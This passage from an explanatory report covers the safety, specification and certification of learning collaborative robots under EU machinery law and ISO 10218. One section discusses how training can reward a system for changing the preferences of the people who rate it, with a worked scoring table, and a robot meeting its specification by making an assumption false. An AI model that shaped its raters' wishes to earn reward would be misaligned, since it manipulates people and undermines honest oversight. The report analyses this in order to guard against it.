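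The rule for detecting a change cannot by itself distinguish a new goal from a slip. In one condition, the simulated person had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step, so with about 14 human steps per session, around three quarters of sessions would contain at least one mistake. The new method still did better than the Bayesian one in this condition, but a real person's mistakes may be less random. The only participant in the physical test was one of the researchers, who switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender.

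The method also requires a complete list of goals, but a worker who invents a new machine has a goal that isn't on the list. The worker and robot must strictly take turns, and the robot needs 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action. Because the robot can guess the wrong goal, an engineer should prove the stopping and release rules for every goal it might infer. If the robot then guesses wrong, it wastes time and may bring the wrong part, but the safety proof still holds.

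### When the robot changes what the person wants

The cooking robot steers people's actions to learn their goal, but other robots try to change the goal itself. Ghose and colleagues cite work in which a robot guides people towards safer goals, but object that this assumes people are uncertain and open to influence. A robot can also change what people want without anyone intending it, because they get used to how it behaves.

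Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that common methods for aligning AI systems wrongly treat people's preferences as fixed. If a system can change the preferences people use to judge it, training may reward it for doing so, even in ways those people would not want.

Suppose a worker prefers slow handovers at first, and rates a slow robot at 6 points a week and a fast one at 2. After a week with a fast robot, the worker gets used to the pace and would rate a fast robot at 9 and a slow one at 3. Which robot scores higher over ten weeks depends on whether we use the worker's initial or later preferences.

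| Preferences used for scoring | Slow robot | Fast robot | Preferred robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's preferences in each week | 60 | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | Fast |
| The preferences at the start | 60 | 20 | Slow |
| The preferences at the end | 60 | 90 | Fast |
| Only the first week | 6 | 2 | Slow |

Training on weekly ratings over the whole period therefore favours the fast robot, which earns its score by changing the worker, even if nobody intends this. The worker may be happy with the outcome, worn down by it, or both.

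If the robot kept following the worker's initial preferences, it would stay slow for ever, even if the worker became more skilled and would have come to prefer fast handovers anyway. A robot that looks only a week ahead has no incentive to change the worker for the sake of later ratings, but it can still change people by accident, and it can't pursue a benefit that takes months.

A stricter rule would allow an influence only if the person approves of it both before and after. This rule blocks the fast robot, but it also blocks a rehabilitation robot that gradually withdraws its help from a patient who wants the help to continue now but will later be glad it was withdrawn. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and found that each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

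Some influence on what people want is unavoidable and often welcome, and teachers and therapists have it too. A patient usually knows what a therapist is trying to achieve and can refuse. A robot's designers could similarly state the intended change and ask for consent beforehand. They could also try to separate natural change from the robot's influence by comparing the person with how they would have developed without the robot, but nobody can observe that alternative. The robot's absence is also not always a neutral standard, because a patient may recover less without it.

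Compliance is difficult to guarantee here because S now depends on the controller. A robot that learns its specification from a worker's verdicts can comply by meeting the worker's wishes or by changing them, and a proof that it satisfies the latest learned formula does not show which it did. The maze robot similarly satisfied its specification by blocking the obstacle and so making an assumption false, but here the robot affects the specification itself. The engineer can at least keep earlier versions of the specification and check how the robot scores on each. In the example, the fast robot's 20 points under the original preferences would reveal the problem.

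### Who may change what

The simplest protection is to restrict who can change which rule.

| Policy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may change any rule. | People can correct the robot immediately. | A passer-by can remove a worker's protection. |
| Only engineers may change rules. | Someone checks every change. | A frightened worker has to wait for an engineer. |
| Anyone may tighten a rule, but only some people may loosen it. | People can protect themselves immediately. | Restrictions accumulate, and some of them cause harm. |

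The third policy is the most sensible starting point, because wrongly tightening a rule usually wastes time, while wrongly loosening one may lead to someone losing a finger. But the robot has to judge whether a rule is tighter by the runs it allows. For example, adding `near` to the stopping rule makes the formula longer but weakens the protection. Strengthening an assumption, unlike tightening a rule, reduces what the robot must guard against. If someone lowers the assumed maximum hand speed from 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s, the robot no longer has to cope with faster hands, so this change needs the same permission as loosening a rule.

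Tightening a rule can cause harm. If a visitor tells the arm to stay three metres away, all deliveries stop. If a bystander tells a rehabilitation robot to keep away from people while a patient is leaning on it, the patient may fall. A tighter rule should therefore take effect through a transition requirement, and some functions, such as supporting the patient, need protection against tightening too.

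Restrictions also accumulate when nobody removes them. If people add two one-square-metre no-go areas every week, a robot in a 40-square-metre room can no longer enter half the floor after ten weeks. An engineer can set temporary restrictions to expire at the end of a shift. Each expiry counts as a loosening that someone approved in advance.

Workers can reasonably loosen their own comfort limits, for example from 80 cm to 60 cm, as long as the arm still keeps the minimum distance that protects against injury. They should not be able to loosen that minimum or a colleague's comfort limit. People become less cautious as they get used to a robot, so a worker's request to reduce a safety margin after a month of good experience is weak evidence that the smaller margin is safe. For the same reason, a robot should not loosen a safety limit because it has inferred that the worker no longer minds.

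Software that revises specifications needs a similar division of power. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), one component proposes revisions based on observed events, and a separate governor checks that each one preserves the protected parts of the current specification. A revision that passes this check must also meet statistical conditions before it takes effect. The second check matters because a revision can leave the stopping rule intact and still introduce a useless delivery rule.

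The test has to account for how the program found its proposal. If a program tries 100 useless revisions on the same recorded runs, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is about 99%. The governor can avoid this by settling on a single proposal and then testing it on runs the program has not used.

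## Approving robots that keep learning

A program can check a proposed revision overnight, but someone outside the factory may also have to approve the robot before it works beside people. Approval procedures mostly follow the V model, in which developers complete the requirements, design and build the product, test it against the requirements and then release it. The test results remain good evidence about the product only while the product and its requirements stay the same.

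Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that this sequence does not fit systems whose functions change during use. They think existing standards keep promising machines, such as drones with learned flight control, out of service, and they call for certification that continues while a system is in use. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews standards and guidance and repeats this argument. It also describes AMLAS, a method that helps developers build a safety argument for a machine-learning component, but only if the component learns from labelled examples before it goes into service. AMLAS would suit a hand detector that engineers train in a laboratory, but not a policy that learns from a worker's pushes at the bench.

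### The case for freezing the robot

Testers can collect enough evidence about a version that never changes. Showing that a hold detector errs less than once in a thousand times takes 2,995 error-free cases, which is seven and a half shifts of testing if a shift has 400 handovers and each supplies one case. If the robot retrains its detector every night, each version provides only 400 cases, too few to show this.

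Freezing also makes it easier to assign blame. If a casting falls on a worker's foot, investigators can rerun the same version and find out whether the manufacturer tested it badly or the factory misused it. If the robot has learned from three workers since then and nobody saved the old version, they may be unable to reproduce the fault. Abeywickrama and colleagues criticise the V model, but they also want regulators to begin by mapping who is responsible for what.

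The argument about blame is the weaker of the two, because saving a copy of every version would largely answer it. The argument about testing applies to any robot whose safety depends on what it learns. A robot that has stopped learning can also become unsafe, because workers who get used to it may start to reach in faster than was assumed when the robot was approved.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

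The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It explicitly covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their manufacturers have to assess the hazards that could arise from the intended evolution, as far as they can foresee them when the machine goes on the market. The control system has to:

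- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space;
- prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase;
- allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe;
- record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

The manufacturer must also provide for a log of the safety software versions that anyone uploads after the sale, covering five years from each upload. The log helps investigators find out which version was running during an accident.

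These rules let a robot's behaviour change within limits the manufacturer sets beforehand, much as a fixed safety core limits a free policy. The safety part of the specification therefore still has to be complete before the robot is sold. Other requirements are much vaguer. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine has to respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and tell operators comprehensibly what it is going to do and why. Someone has to define "appropriately" before anyone can check a trace against it.

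The manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity. A factory takes on the manufacturer's duties for a machine if it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs certain additional protection. The manufacturer therefore remains responsible when the machine learns in ways the manufacturer planned. But the factory would take on those duties for the modified machine if it retrained the arm to carry hot castings, which the manufacturer never planned, and had to add a guard and alter the safety control system to match.

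### Who has to check a learned safety function

For some products, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess them. Whether the bench robot needs one depends on what the learned part does.

| Part of the bench robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A learning policy, with separate fixed safety functions | The manufacturer |
| A conventional hand detector, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows official standards or specifications that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
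| A hand detector that keeps learning | A notified body |
| A hand detector trained before the sale and then frozen | Disputed |

The first row applies only if safety does not depend on the policy. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the engineer relies on training to make the arm offer blades handle first, the policy itself arguably performs a safety function, and a notified body has to assess it.

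The last row is disputed because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that learn after the sale or also those that adapted their parameters in earlier training, which it considers far more common. The narrow reading fits the wording better, since the rules on risk assessment refer to an intended evolution during the machine's life. But there is a good reason for the wide reading. A notified body is required partly because it is uncertain how to assess the risks of a new technology, and a frozen neural network is also hard to assess.

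Type-examination is the most familiar of the available procedures. The notified body examines the technical documents and a specimen of the machine, then either issues a certificate for at most five years or refuses and gives the manufacturer detailed reasons. If the manufacturer later modifies the approved type in a way that may affect its compliance, the notified body has to approve an addition to the certificate. Outsiders may learn little from these decisions because the notified body generally needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report.

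### After the amendments of 2026

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because those requirements might overlap with the rules for machinery. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

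The European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Under the amended text (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), these requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly performs safety functions that mechanical safeguards or people used to perform. Whether workers lose protection depends on what the Commission writes. The timetable alone does not create a gap, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products would also have applied only from 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour still apply from January 2027.

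### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

Standards turn general legal duties into distances, forces and tests. The second part of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for collaborative robots. It covers two main ways of working near a moving arm. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm keeps far enough away to stop before it reaches a person. With power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person, but the contact must stay below limits meant to prevent injury. The annex on separation distance is normative, so it is part of the standard's requirements, while the annex on limits for clamping and brief contact is informative and only gives guidance.

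The 250 mm/s figure appears in two places, neither of them as a general speed limit for collaborative work. According to IBF Solutions, robots need a "reduced speed" function that holds them to at most 250 mm/s. The first part of the standard also puts small, weak and slow robots in a separate class, Class I. The limits for this class are a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 mm/s, according to Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the classes determine the functional safety requirements, which concern how reliably the safety functions have to work.

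No heading in the table of contents of the second part of ISO's standard mentions learning. However, only a robot application can be validated as collaborative under the standard, and the application includes the workpieces and the task program. If a robot arm learns a new way to hand over a part, the task program has arguably changed, and the earlier validation may no longer cover it. The standard also applies only to workplaces with adult workers and little or no public access, so a rehabilitation robot in a clinic needs other standards.

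### One update, three kinds of approval

Suppose workers at the bench have often pulled the arm towards themselves during handovers. The robot retrains its policy on these corrections overnight. The new version offers parts 20 cm closer to the worker and starts moving earlier, which shortens a handover from 12 seconds to 9. The shield and the hand detector stay the same.

#### An approved envelope

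Regulators could approve an envelope, a set of limits within which the behaviour may change without further approval. For the bench robot, these could be a marked space, a maximum load and the shield's rule about speed. The manufacturer has to show that:

- every behaviour within the limits is acceptably safe, including behaviours the first policy never produced;
- learning cannot alter the shield or get around it;
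- the assumptions about hands, brakes and sensors are true throughout the envelope.

The new policy stays within the limits, so it can start work the next morning. The shield's proof still holds because it covers any policy. But the arm now stands closer to the worker and may block the camera's view of the worker's hand. If testers tried the hand detector only with the arm in its old positions, they have no evidence that it works in the new ones. They should have tested it throughout the marked space from the beginning, which would have taken about 15,000 trials at 2,995 in each of five areas.

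An envelope therefore requires more evidence at the start but allows quick updates later. The Machinery Regulation comes closest to this approach by confining a self-evolving machine to a defined task and movement space. Like a shield, an envelope does not prevent harms that nobody has listed, so an update that made the arm hand over blades edge first would also pass.

#### Approval of each update

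Alternatively, the robot could start using the new version only after an assessor approves it. The assessor needs an exact description of what changed, a repeat of the old tests to find anything the update made worse, and new tests for the new behaviour. In this example, the testers would put a dummy hand in the zone 2,995 times with the arm in its new positions. They would also retest the hold detector, because workers now grip the part at a different angle.

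This could uncover the blocked camera before anyone gets hurt and leaves a clear record of who approved which version. But if the tests take seven or eight shifts and the robot retrains every night, new versions arrive much faster than anyone can approve them, so the factory would have to combine seven or eight nights of learning into one release. If a worker first pulls the arm closer just after a version has gone to the testers, they might have to keep pulling it for about 15 shifts, until the testers have finished with that version and the next.

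Approval also comes too early to show how workers will respond once they are used to a quicker arm.

#### A safety argument kept up to date

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Chance and colleagues mention UL 4600, a standard that guides developers of driverless vehicles in writing one. The factory could keep its safety case up to date with monitoring data from the bench. The claim that a moving arm never touches a hand in the shared zone depends on three other claims.

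| Claim | Data that keep it current | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops within 0.2 seconds. | Duration of every stop | None, since the speed and load limits are the same |
| No hand crosses the 30 cm strip faster than 1 m/s. | Speed of every hand that crosses | Workers may start to reach in faster. |
| The detector misses fewer than one hand in a thousand. | Comparison with a second sensor | The old tests do not cover the arm's new positions. |

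The engineers would test the detector again before they release the update, because the third claim has lost part of its evidence. They could check the second claim while the robot works. Suppose that after two weeks the monitor records a hand at 1.1 m/s. The second claim is now false, but the hand still needs 0.27 seconds to cross the strip, so the arm stops in time. The engineers can widen the strip to 40 cm, which restores the old safety margin for hands moving at up to 1.3 m/s. For the monitoring to protect anyone, someone has to decide beforehand which readings require action and who may stop the robot.

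Rare failures are harder to monitor. Suppose the update triples the detector's error rate to three in a thousand, and 40 hands enter the zone per shift while the arm is moving. The chance that the detector misses none of the 400 hands in the next ten shifts is still 0.997⁴⁰⁰, or about 30%. A hundred robots running the same version would collect the data a hundred times as fast, but robots that learn from their own workers soon differ from each other.

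At the bench, nightly changes to the policy could therefore stay within approved limits, while changes to the hand detector would need separate approval. In both cases, the factory has to monitor how people behave. Manufacturers keep the records required by the Machinery Regulation only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, not for this monitoring. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after their sale, among others, by August 2028.
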